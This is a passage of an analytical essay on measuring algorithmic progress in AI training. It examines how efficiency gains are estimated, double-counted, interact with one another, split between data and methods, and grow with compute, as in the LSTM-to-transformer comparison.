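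The estimate depends heavily on which Llama models are used to calculate k. Llama 2 alone gives 4-fold a year, Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Using one k for every method again assumes parallel lines. The study makes this assumption because it lacks the data to test it, and notes that savings might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21.

### The choice of threshold and reference

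The measured gain depends heavily on which score researchers use for the comparison, though it wouldn't if f were constant and every run used the least compute that could reach its score. The 44-fold gain since AlexNet becomes 30-fold if AlexNet's training stops after 62 passes, because the last 28 passes used 31% of the compute and barely raised the score. A slightly larger network that stopped training earlier might have matched the full run's score with less compute. Part of the 44-fold gain therefore reflects how long AlexNet's developers chose to train the network.

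Better methods appear to contribute more when the threshold is harder. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, early networks can reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, so better methods seem to contribute little, but they might need an astronomical amount to reach a hard one, so better methods seem to account for nearly all of the gain. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the choice of threshold could change Hernandez and Brown's measured pace by around a factor of ten.

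Language models show a smaller spread. Ho and colleagues also directly measured how much compute later models needed to match three well-known ones. The requirement halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's level of performance, every 5.9 months for GPT-2's and every 6.9 months for Gopher's, which are yearly gains of 1.7-fold, 4.1-fold and 3.3-fold. Each estimate rests on few models, so some of the difference is probably noise.

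Measured efficiency growth also depends on the reference method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at 2-fold when measured against ordinary transformers. A forecaster who applies the 63% rate to today's transformers is therefore expecting gains that this series doesn't show.

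### Estimates that measure different things

The study combines measured and published gains and extrapolates them to the compute of 2023. It estimates a 3,360-fold gain over LSTMs between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. It compares this with the 22,000-fold figure, which Ho and colleagues calculated for the shorter period from 2014 to 2023. Over the full eleven years, an 8-month doubling time would give about 93,000-fold, so the gap would be about 28-fold rather than 6.5-fold.

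Other estimates are much higher. A newsletter post by Epoch AI lists one by Aaron Scher from 2025, with a median of 16-fold a year and a best guess of 20-fold, within an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Scher picked a level of capability, found models that reached it with less and less compute, and fitted a line. The post explains that this method is fragile when there are few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies a gain of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, per year.

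The post's author, who also worked on Ho and colleagues' study, puts the rate at around 10-fold a year once all training compute counts, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. But he notes a reason for doubt. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10-fold a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, although the two models are not that different in design. He suspects that better data and changes that help more at larger scale explain much of the gain.

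Estimates can also agree by accident. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) starts from three figures that appear to confirm one another: Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8 months, a guess of about 4-fold a year (a halving time of 6 months) by Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of 3-fold a year (7.5 months) based on the falling price of running models. Byrnes argues that each figure has a different cause.

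Byrnes thinks the 8-month figure mostly reflects a few old changes of method whose benefit has grown as models grew, and that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. The price figure concerns inference, or running a finished model. Byrnes attributes it mainly to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. The price figure doesn't measure the compute needed to train the best model, so it can't be used as A in the formula.

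Byrnes roughly estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and better data, come to less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. He says he has no experience training language models, and he relies heavily on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for his numbers. Some of his readers also suggested that Amodei meant 4-fold only as the current rate. But his main point, that three numbers of similar size don't support one another if they measure different quantities, doesn't depend on his estimate.

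| Estimate | What it counts | Gain per year | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning methods since 2018 | 1.3× | 0.11 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Known innovations, against LSTMs, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 0.32 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, by text prediction | 2.7× | 0.43 |
| Price-based estimate quoted by Byrnes | Cost of running models | 3× | 0.48 |
| Amodei, quoted by Byrnes | Gains in training and in use of hardware | 4× | 0.60 |
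| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training, by benchmarks | 6× | 0.78 |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | All training, including post-training | 10× | 1.0 |
| Scher, listed by Epoch AI | Mostly pre-training, by matching models | 16× | 1.2 |

If actual compute grows 4.1-fold a year, effective compute grows 8.6-fold a year when efficiency improves 2.1-fold a year, and 66-fold when it improves 16-fold. Over five years, these two growth rates lead to totals that differ by 4.4 orders of magnitude. That gap is far larger than any interaction in the examples so far, so the result of a test for synergy that uses published rates depends mostly on which efficiency estimate is chosen.

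### Counting the same gain twice

Dollar costs combine factors that the formula separates. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOP needed to train a network to the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell 10-fold. Less than a year after the public contest DawnBench was announced, entrants had cut the dollar cost of reaching the same accuracy 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. Better methods explain only part of this drop. Chips also improved, cloud computing became cheaper as providers modernised and competed, and programmers used more of the chips' potential speed.

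Dividing 184 by 10 leaves an 18-fold gain in FLOP per dollar, which belongs in H. The true gain for the contest was probably higher, because the 10-fold reduction in compute built up over several years. At the measured pace of one halving every 17 months, a year of better methods would reduce the compute needed only 1.6-fold, leaving a gain of over 100-fold to come from everything else.

Treating the whole 184 as algorithmic efficiency and then multiplying it by the 18-fold gain in FLOP per dollar gives about 3,400, which is 1.26 OOM too high. Taking H from specification sheets can instead make the product too low, because they list peak speeds and leave out both cloud discounts and utilisation, the share of peak speed that a program achieves. If peak speed per dollar only doubled over the same period, the product would be 10 × 2 = 20 against a measured gain of 184, and the 0.96 OOM gap would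 look like a strong positive interaction.

Double counting in the labs' own figures is most likely to involve utilisation. Byrnes imagines a lab that runs its chips at 60% of peak speed and then buys more. The chips spend longer waiting for one another, so utilisation falls to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers have made a real 1.5-fold improvement, which the lab may well list as an algorithmic gain. But if the lab tripled its chips, the run performs three times as many operations as before, and that count already includes the engineers' work. Multiplying 3 by 1.5 to get 4.5 would count their work twice.

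Software can therefore raise H. FlashAttention, a faster way to organise one of the main calculations in a transformer, sped up some training runs 3-fold without changing the number of operations. These gains are also limited, because utilisation can't exceed 100%. A program that runs at a third of peak speed, as OpenAI assumed for AlexNet, can gain at most 0.48 OOM in total this way.

Gains from low-precision arithmetic are harder to assign to H or A. Chips can work faster on numbers with fewer digits, if the training method still works despite the rounding. If researchers count each operation as one FLOP whatever its precision, the gain appears in H. If they convert everything to a fixed precision, the chip looks no faster and the gain appears in A, as a method that needs less arithmetic. Either convention works, but an analyst who takes H from a source that uses the first and A from a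 source that uses the second will count the gain twice.

Low precision is another real but small example of interaction. Byrnes describes a chip that supports lower-precision numbers, together with work on the training method to make them usable, for a combined saving of 1.3-fold. If the chip is no faster at the old precision and older chips can't exploit the lower-precision numbers, neither change gains anything alone, so the whole combined gain of 0.11 OOM comes from interaction.

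OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a recent program called nanochat reaches the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better use of the chips for 2.5, better learning methods for 5 and better data for 8. The first two belong in H and multiply to 15, and the last two belong in A and multiply to 40. Only the 600 comes from recorded costs, and other splits would fit it equally well. Anyone who credited the whole 600 to algorithms and then treated hardware progress as a separate gain would probably count about a factor of ten twice.

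### Gains that fit none of the three factors well

Data quality is usually counted in A, because a model trained on better text needs less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Ho and colleagues can't separate better data from better use of data. In experiments that measure text prediction, models trained on different collections are hard to compare, because a model's error depends on the text it has to predict.

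Distillation fits the formula less well. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger BERT with 3% of its training compute, an apparent 33-fold efficiency gain. But developers had to train BERT first, so the two models together took 103% of BERT's compute. The gain also stops at the larger model's level. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that if the biggest model so far took 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets developers reach that level with less compute but doesn't let a new run of 10^25 FLOP go beyond it. Multiplying the largest run's compute by 33 would therefore predict a model that distillation can't produce. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its estimate for a related reason, that their own training compute is only part of the compute behind them.

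Some new methods do things that the old ones can't do at any scale. If the old method's performance levels off below the new method's, no amount of compute lets it match the new method, so f(C) doesn't exist. Effective compute is then undefined, or infinite if it must have a value.

Longer context windows, which let a model handle more text at once, are a milder case. They open up tasks that a model with a short window can't attempt, and they improve prediction a little. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly effect of longer windows on prediction error is 10% to 60% of the effect they attribute to algorithms.

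The measured rates almost entirely leave out post-training, the further training that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. Ho and colleagues exclude it, along with prompting techniques and search. A 2023 estimate listed by Epoch AI found that individual techniques of this kind can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, depending on the task. Anthropic gives an informal figure of 3-fold a year without explaining it. Labs publish too little about the compute they use for post-training for outsiders to work out a trend.

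Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, fit the formula least well. One estimate in Epoch AI's list is that early reasoning models gained as much on GPQA and MATH, two sets of difficult science and mathematics questions, as they would have from roughly 10 times the pre-training compute, or nearly a year of growth at the trend rate. But part of that gain comes from doing far more computation for every answer, and S covers only training. If analysts include the 10-fold gain in A, they count the benefit but not the extra computation. If they exclude the gain, two models with the same effective compute can get very different scores because one thinks for longer.

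## Whether separate algorithm and data gains multiply with one another

Algorithmic efficiency, the A in the formula, is the combined effect of many separate improvements to the network, to how training corrects its errors, and to the text it learns from. Researchers usually measure these improvements one at a time. Multiplying the results gives the right total only if each improvement helps as much alongside the others as it does alone, and experiments can show that it doesn't.

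The simplest test measures how much compute each of four training recipes needs to reach the same score: one with neither improvement, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. The figures below are invented, in units of 10^20 FLOP.

| Case | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Combined gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 8× | 0 |
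| Overlapping | 80 | 40 | 20 | 16 | 5× | −0.20 OOM |
| Complementary | 80 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 16× | +0.30 OOM |

In every row, the first improvement alone halves the compute needed and the second alone cuts it to a quarter, so the pair should give an 8-fold gain if the gains multiply. The pair in the first row does give 8-fold, and the difference in base-10 logs is 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.60 = 0. In the second row the pair gives only 5-fold, and the difference is 0.70 − 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.20. This could happen if both improvements fix the same problem, such as unstable training, leaving little for the second to fix. In the third row the pair gives 16-fold, and the difference is 1.20 − 0.30 − 0.60 = +0.30, perhaps because one improvement makes the other easier to use.

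A common shortcut is the ablation, in which researchers start from a good modern recipe and remove one part at a time. This can make improvements that help each other seem to interfere. In the complementary row, removing the first improvement from the full recipe raises the compute from 5 to 20, which looks like a 4-fold gain, and removing the second raises it from 5 to 40, which looks like an 8-fold gain. Those gains multiply to 32, so the true combined gain of 16 looks like a shortfall.

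This reversal is exact for any two improvements. If C₀, C₁, C₂ and C₁₂ are the compute figures with neither improvement, the first alone, the second alone, and both, then adding the improvements gives an interaction of log(C₁ × C₂) − log(C₀ × C₁₂). Removing them gives the same expression with the sign changed. With more than two improvements, the sign still flips if they interact only in pairs.

### Four changes to the transformer

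Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran ablations of this kind for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reduce its prediction error to 5.3, the lowest level that every version reached. At that level, the model is about as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely options. Reaching it takes roughly 10^15 FLOP. The final experiments ran for three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips.

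They looked at four changes developers have made since the original transformer of 2017. A newer activation function, the formula each unit in the network applies to its input, gave a 1.17-fold gain. A newer way of marking word order gave 1.44-fold. The third change was to normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network to keep them in a workable range. Normalising before each block of calculations instead of after gave 1.87-fold, and a simpler formula for it gave another 1.09-fold. The last change, a different schedule for shrinking the learning steps, gave a gain of less than 5%.

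If these gains multiplied, the four changes together would make the transformer 3.55 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer with all four undone, and the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as that one. The interaction is log₁₀(1.33/3.55), or −0.43 orders of magnitude.

They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but they measured 7.9-fold, which is 0.44 OOM lower. This adds almost nothing to the first result, because nearly all of the shortfall comes from the same four small changes. Dividing out the gain from those changes, 3.55-fold predicted and 1.33-fold measured, leaves 6.1-fold and 5.9-fold for the step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer, so the prediction and the measurement nearly agree on that step.

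Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by analogy with a car. A Ford Model T engine may run far worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who tested each part this way would overestimate its contribution to progress.

I find this explanation plausible, but it describes parts that need one another, which is the complementary case in the table. The negative figure therefore shows that we can't multiply gains from ablations, but not that the changes interfere with one another. If the changes interact only in pairs, adding each one separately to the Retro transformer would give gains that multiply to 1.33²/3.55, or about 0.5, so at least one of them would have made that transformer worse.

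That is odd enough to suggest that part of the shortfall comes from how they measured it. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. In a footnote, they compare individual training runs instead and find a 2.7-fold gain for the modern transformer over the Retro one, and 5.9-fold over the LSTM. With the 2.7-fold gain, the interaction shrinks to −0.12 OOM, and multiplying overstates the combined gain by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2.7. The single-change gains seem to come from individual runs too, so the 2.7-fold gain is probably the fairer number to compare with 3.55.

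The footnote's 5.9 isn't comparable with the 21.7, because the 21.7 includes a factor of about 6 from the fitted curves. On individual runs, the step from LSTM to Retro transformer is a factor of 5.9/2.7, or 2.2. This makes the prediction 7.8, and the interaction is again −0.12 OOM.

Better tuning could also shrink the gaps that Gundlach and colleagues measured, as they acknowledge. They adjusted the learning rate, the size of the correction at each step, for every ablated model but left most other settings alone, and a recipe with one part missing may need several of them to change. For example, they found that AdamW, the usual rule for turning errors into corrections, was 1.67 times as efficient as an older, simpler rule, while another research group found very little difference with the right settings.

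The gain from an optimizer, or correction rule, can also depend on the type of network. The Adam family of optimizers helps transformers, yet most of the best LSTMs used simpler rules.

Gundlach and colleagues still estimate total progress at small scale by multiplying. They multiply their own factor of 7.9 by 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, which gives 75.8. The last three factors come from other people's work, and nobody has tested whether the four multiply. The total would be lower if the gains overlap, and could exceed the paper's limit of 100 for small runs if they reinforce one another.

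An ablation can even give an infinite gain. Hernandez and Brown cite a 14-fold reduction in compute from batch normalisation, an earlier kind of normalisation, in image classifiers. When they removed it from ShuffleNet, the network that gave them their 25-fold gain over AlexNet, the network didn't learn at all, though they suspected that it would have learned with more careful starting values. They also credited at least a 4.3-fold gain to sparsity, which means leaving out many of the connections between units. Multiplying 4.3 by 14 gives 60, more than twice ShuffleNet's whole gain, even without a third improvement they thought important. The 14 comes from a different network and a higher accuracy, which is one reason such numbers are hard to apply to other networks. They wrote that efficiency gains may compose in a "non-linear manner".

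### Adding improvements to an older recipe

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, took a copy of GPT-2 without layer normalisation, rotary position encoding (the newer way of marking word order) or FlashAttention, and added them one at a time, then all together. They trained every version for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps each needed to match the plain model's final prediction error.

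| Change | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Product of the three | 3.65× | 1.92× |
| All three together, measured | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Interaction | −0.02 OOM | −0.03 OOM |

These gains very nearly multiply, and the shortfall of 5% to 6% is probably within the noise. FlashAttention only makes each step faster, so it shouldn't reduce the number of steps, yet it showed a 6% gain in the smaller model. The experiment tests only one pair, layer normalisation and rotary encoding. These change quite different parts of a network, so one would expect them to interact little.

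Even two improvements that combine well in one network may not do so in another. *OmniOpt* (2026), a comparison of optimizers, tests two refinements to an optimizer called Muon, separately and together. In a transformer with 350 million parameters, one refinement lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 16.60 to 16.52, and the other lowered it to 16.57. Using both lowered it to 16.51, a gain of 0.09, compared with the 0.11 expected from adding the separate gains. In Gated DeltaNet, a network that replaces the transformer's attention calculation with one that takes less compute, the pair did no better than the better refinement alone. These differences are only hundredths of a point, so I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from them.

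### Crossing recipes with datasets

The biggest test of this kind so far concerns data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better training data. He admitted that, without detailed evidence, his case was "just vibes", and proposed testing it by training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on each year's data, with the same compute. He expected the data to matter more than the recipe.

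A year later, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published a larger version, *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public model recipe, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2, and one public text collection. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens (pieces of text) from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to predict which text will improve a model.

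Prediction errors on different texts aren't comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They trained at five levels of compute from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text for each combination. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of data improvements were worth 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of recipe improvements were worth 3.7 times as much.

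The separate gains multiply to 44-fold over six years. But Patel and Han also compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, and that joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The interaction is 1.18 − 1.08 − 0.57 = −0.47 OOM, so multiplying the separate gains overstates the joint gain about threefold. Their error bars are too small to explain the difference. The separate gains are 1.51-fold and 1.24-fold a year, and even the low ends of their ranges, 1.45 and 1.19, multiply to 1.73, which is above the joint gain's upper limit of 1.65. Patel and Han warn that the true uncertainty is larger, mainly because they could tune so few settings.

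Whether better data and better recipes overlap or reinforce each other again depends on the starting point. They overlap if the separate gains are measured from the 2019 recipe and data. If the gains are measured from the 2025 end, the two reinforce each other, even though the underlying numbers are the same.

Patel and Han nevertheless conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. They scored every pairing of seven recipes and seven datasets at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. A model in which each recipe and each dataset adds a fixed number of points explained 88% of the variation in the scores. The other 12% is interaction plus noise, and the noise is substantial because they trained each pairing only once.

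A test of whether gains add in points is also a test of whether they multiply in compute, but only if the score is a straight line in the logarithm of compute, with the same slope for every recipe and dataset. Each tenfold gain in compute then adds the same number of points, so gains that multiply in compute add in points. The 50-step task did not meet this condition, and its gains seemed to reinforce one another in points. A curve that flattens has the opposite effect. If the first tenfold gain adds 10 points and the next adds only 5, two independent tenfold improvements add 10 points each alone but 15 together.

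Even if recipes and data improved at steady rates over the seven years, 88% would be weak evidence that their gains are independent. Suppose the combined gain falls the full 0.47 OOM short when both are at their newest, and the shortfall grows evenly towards that corner of the grid. A model that only adds the two gains would still explain 97% of the variation, because most of the 49 pairings are far from the corner. A model can therefore explain a high percentage of the variation and still get the combined gain wrong by a factor of three. Comparing the two ends directly gives better evidence, and it shows a shortfall.

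### The speedrun record

Since 2024, programmers have competed in the NanoGPT speedrun to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error in the shortest time. Everyone uses the same text and eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the main track limits the model to about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. With data and model size fixed, the gains came almost entirely from methods that need fewer operations, while better use of the chips contributed only about 1.1-fold. If the contest's starting point represents the methods of 2019, when GPT-2 came out, the records up to 2026 reduced the compute needed roughly 30-fold, or 1.6-fold a year.

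Each contestant starts from the current record, so the gains from successive records must multiply to the total, as in Bixby's chain of solver versions. An idea that only repeats what earlier ones achieved sets no record, and one that depends on an earlier idea is measured by what it adds to the current record. The 30-fold figure already includes every interaction among the methods, so it is more trustworthy than a product of gains from separate ablations, but it can't show how large the interactions were.

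Some of the gain is probably specific to the contest, where people tune settings for one model size and one target. The contest's founder expects some of the tricks won't carry over to larger models. But most of the methods did transfer to a second track with a larger model, with similar gains.

Better data would increase this gain further. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2 on newer, filtered web text and matched the original on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. He needed fewer than 10 billion tokens, against perhaps 100 billion for the original. Multiplying this 10-fold saving by the 30-fold gain from methods gives 300-fold, or about 2.3-fold a year. If the combined gain fell short of this product by as much as it did in Patel and Han's experiment, it would be about 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

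Part of the 10-fold saving also comes from reusing text less often, rather than from better text. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, while Karpathy's model saw each text once. How often to reuse a text is a choice of method, so this part of the saving could easily be counted under both data and methods.

### How much of the progress is data

If the gains in Patel and Han's experiment multiplied exactly, data would account for 66% of the total in logarithms, whatever the order. They fall short of that, so data's share depends on which gain is counted first. With both separate gains measured from 2019, counting data first gives 12-fold from data and only a further 1.25-fold from the recipes, so data's share is 92%. Counting the recipes first gives 3.7-fold from the recipes and about a further 4-fold from data, so data's share is 52%. Data therefore accounts for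 most of the gain in this experiment in either order, but its share could be anywhere from just over half to nearly all.

Millidge's own evidence came from larger models. Qwen3, a 2025 model family from Alibaba, has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He attributed the improvement to training data that is much closer to the benchmark tasks, including synthetic text, mathematics and code. As further evidence, he cited the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell labelled training data, which was around $1 billion each.

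Gundlach and colleagues suggest a smaller role for data. They cite a comparison in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another in training efficiency at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, though the comparison's own new collection reportedly gave a 10-fold gain. They ran no experiments with data, and their extrapolated total for methods accounts for most of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate on a log scale.

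The two sides are partly measuring different things. The 22,000-fold figure is based on how well models predict text, and training on data full of exam-style questions might hardly improve that while raising benchmark scores a lot. Millidge's argument is therefore much stronger for benchmark-based estimates of progress than for the 22,000-fold figure.

It is also unclear what counts as data. AlphaGo Zero learned from games that it played against itself, so its algorithm produced its data. Many recent models learn by attempting tasks that a program can check. The tasks and the training method would each have been of little use without the other. When gains depend on each other like this, there is no right way to divide the credit between algorithms and data.

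In Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, Anson Ho notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He argues that better data explains this more easily than methods whose advantage grows with compute do. But some estimates that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress, and he isn't convinced that either explanation accounts for all of it.

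Patel and Han are also cautious about their own result. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about 30,000 times less than GPT-3. They suggest that a small model has so little capacity that it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think better recipes mainly helped by making very large training runs possible. Their runs were too small to measure that benefit, so their estimate of a 3.7-fold gain from recipes may be far too low for the largest models.

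## Algorithms whose advantage grows with compute

Researchers call a method scale-dependent if its gain over an older one changes with the amount of compute. Patel and Han suspect that better recipes help more at large scale. If so, the compute-equivalent gain f(C) rises with C, and a bigger budget and a better method together produce more than the product of their separate gains. This effect has more direct evidence than any other way compute and algorithms could reinforce each other, and most of that evidence concerns one change, from the LSTM to the transformer.

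Data on finished models can't settle the question, because that would take frontier models trained at very different scales with the same methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves that comparison to later work.

### The scaling experiments

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues trained their own networks at many sizes. They compared a modern transformer, a "Retro" transformer with the four newer parts undone, and an LSTM of the kind available in 2012. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They trained every network on the same web text, in pieces of 128 tokens, using 40 tokens per parameter. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per training token, the largest transformer run took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP and the largest LSTM run about half that.

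The researchers took some care to make the comparison fair to the LSTM. They tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of network, trying eight values at each of eleven sizes. They left out a standard LSTM technique that randomly switches off units during training, because it raised the error from 5.9 to 6.5 in their test. They also used a single layer, because one-layer LSTMs beat two-layer LSTMs at every size.

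They then treated 1.9 as the error that no amount of training removes, subtracted it from every error, and fitted the power law k/C^γ to the best runs above 10^16 FLOP.

| Network | k | γ | Removable error left after ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 85.7% |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 81.5% |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 80.7% |

The two transformers improve at almost the same rate, which suggests that the changes made since 2017 shift the curve without changing its slope much. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it falls further behind as compute grows. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reduce the removable error to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5. The transformer's advantage therefore almost quadrupled as its own compute increased roughly 27-fold.

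Extending the curves to the compute of notable models in 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives an advantage of about 77-fold. Ho and colleagues had attributed a 60-fold gain to the same switch. Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20- to 50-fold from the original transformer's results in machine translation. The smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, and a rival of similar quality took 7.7 × 10^19, or 23 times as much. The larger transformer took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and its rival 1.2 × 10^21, or 52 times as much. These results are consistent with an advantage that grows with scale, but there are only two comparisons, and the second rival was an ensemble of networks, which increased its compute.

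### Deriving the advantage from two power laws

The fitted curves give a formula for the advantage at any scale. Suppose a Retro transformer trains with T FLOP, and E is the compute an LSTM would need to match it. At equal error:

74.9 / T^0.089 = 39.7 / E^0.067

Solving for E gives

E = 7.7 × 10^−5 × T^1.328

where 1.328 is 0.089/0.067. Dividing by T gives the transformer's algorithmic efficiency, with the LSTM as the reference:

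A = 7.7 × 10^−5 × T^0.328

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by 10^0.328, or 2.1.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale the formula gives an advantage of about 1,400, close to their 1,309, and the rounding of the exponents probably explains the difference. Their figure is the product of 352 for the switch from the LSTM to the transformer and 3.7 for a later correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Everything else in their estimate, mainly mixture-of-experts networks, adds a factor of about 2.6, for a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs between 2012 and 2023. On a log scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that total.

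The 1,400 is how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The same two curves give a much smaller advantage if the LSTM is trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP instead, because the transformer that matches it needs far less compute, and transformers have a smaller advantage at small scale.

| Compute held fixed | Advantage if the transformer uses it | Advantage if the LSTM uses it |
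|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP | 29× | 13× |
| 10^20 FLOP | 280× | 70× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 1,400× | 230× |

Both columns are correct, but calculating effective compute requires the middle one, because the formula multiplies a run's actual compute by A. That column relies on a much longer extrapolation. A 1,400-fold advantage at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP means that an LSTM would need 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM in the experiment. The 230-fold figure requires extrapolating the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude and the transformer curve by between two and three.

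### Rebalancing data and parameters

The 3.7-fold correction changes how developers split compute between model size and training text, and involves no new kind of network. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into larger models and only a little into more text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it.

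Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much extra compute the older advice requires, without training any models. Assuming Hoffmann and colleagues' error formula is correct, they calculated the error of a model that followed Kaplan's allocation, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and text as C^0.27, where C is compute. They then calculated how much compute a balanced model would need to reach the same error. The two recipes are nearly equal between about 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP. The balanced recipe is 1.8 times as efficient at 10^21 FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22, and 7.3 times at 10^23. In the long run the gain grows roughly as the square root of compute, because a model on the older recipe has too little text for its size and the shortage gets worse as it grows.

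These figures depend on how one reads the older advice. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports Kaplan and colleagues' rule as parameters growing as C^0.88, and comes close to reproducing it by copying their batch size and learning-rate schedule, which began with a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of the length of the run. Using 0.88 in the same calculation raises the gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP from 3.7-fold to about 12-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how many developers followed the older rule, so the actual gain from rebalancing may have been smaller than calculated.

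The gain from rebalancing also depends on which run's compute is held fixed. It is 3.7-fold when the unbalanced run uses 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but a balanced run of that size matches an unbalanced one about seven times as large. With the second figure, rebalancing would account for a factor of about 7 and the switch from LSTM to transformer for about 185. The total would still be 1,309-fold, because it compares the balanced transformer directly with the LSTM.

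### What this adds when gains arrive together

Suppose a lab trains LSTMs with 10^20 FLOP. Switching to transformers alone would multiply its effective compute by about 280, and using ten times as much compute alone would multiply it by 10. The product is 2,800, but the formula gives about 6,000 for both changes together, because the transformer advantage grows to about 600 at 10^21 FLOP. The interaction adds 0.33 OOM, or nearly four months of progress at the trend rate of 1.06 OOM a year. The lab would therefore see a lower error than the product of the separate gains implies.

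A lab that already uses transformers gets no such bonus. If it raises its compute tenfold, its effective compute rises 21-fold in LSTM terms, since 10^1.328 is 21. But its removable error still falls by 18.5%, as it does with any tenfold increase in a Retro transformer's compute. An LSTM would need 21 times as much compute to achieve the same reduction, so a tenfold increase in LSTM compute reduces removable error by less.

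The lab's release in the earlier example combined a 3-fold gain in hardware, a 5-fold gain in budget and a 4-fold gain in methods, for a total of 60. Measured against LSTMs, and assuming that the 4-fold gain is the same at every scale for transformers, these gains become 4.3, 8.5 and 6.3, for a total of about 230. The interaction between the three is still zero, because changing the reference raises each factor to the power 1.328. In logarithms, the release grows from 1.78 to 2.36 OOM, but the trend grows by the same factor, so the jump is still worth about 1.7 years of ordinary progress. An analyst who measured the release against LSTMs but the trend against transformers would get 2.2 years, and might mistake the extra half-year for compounding.

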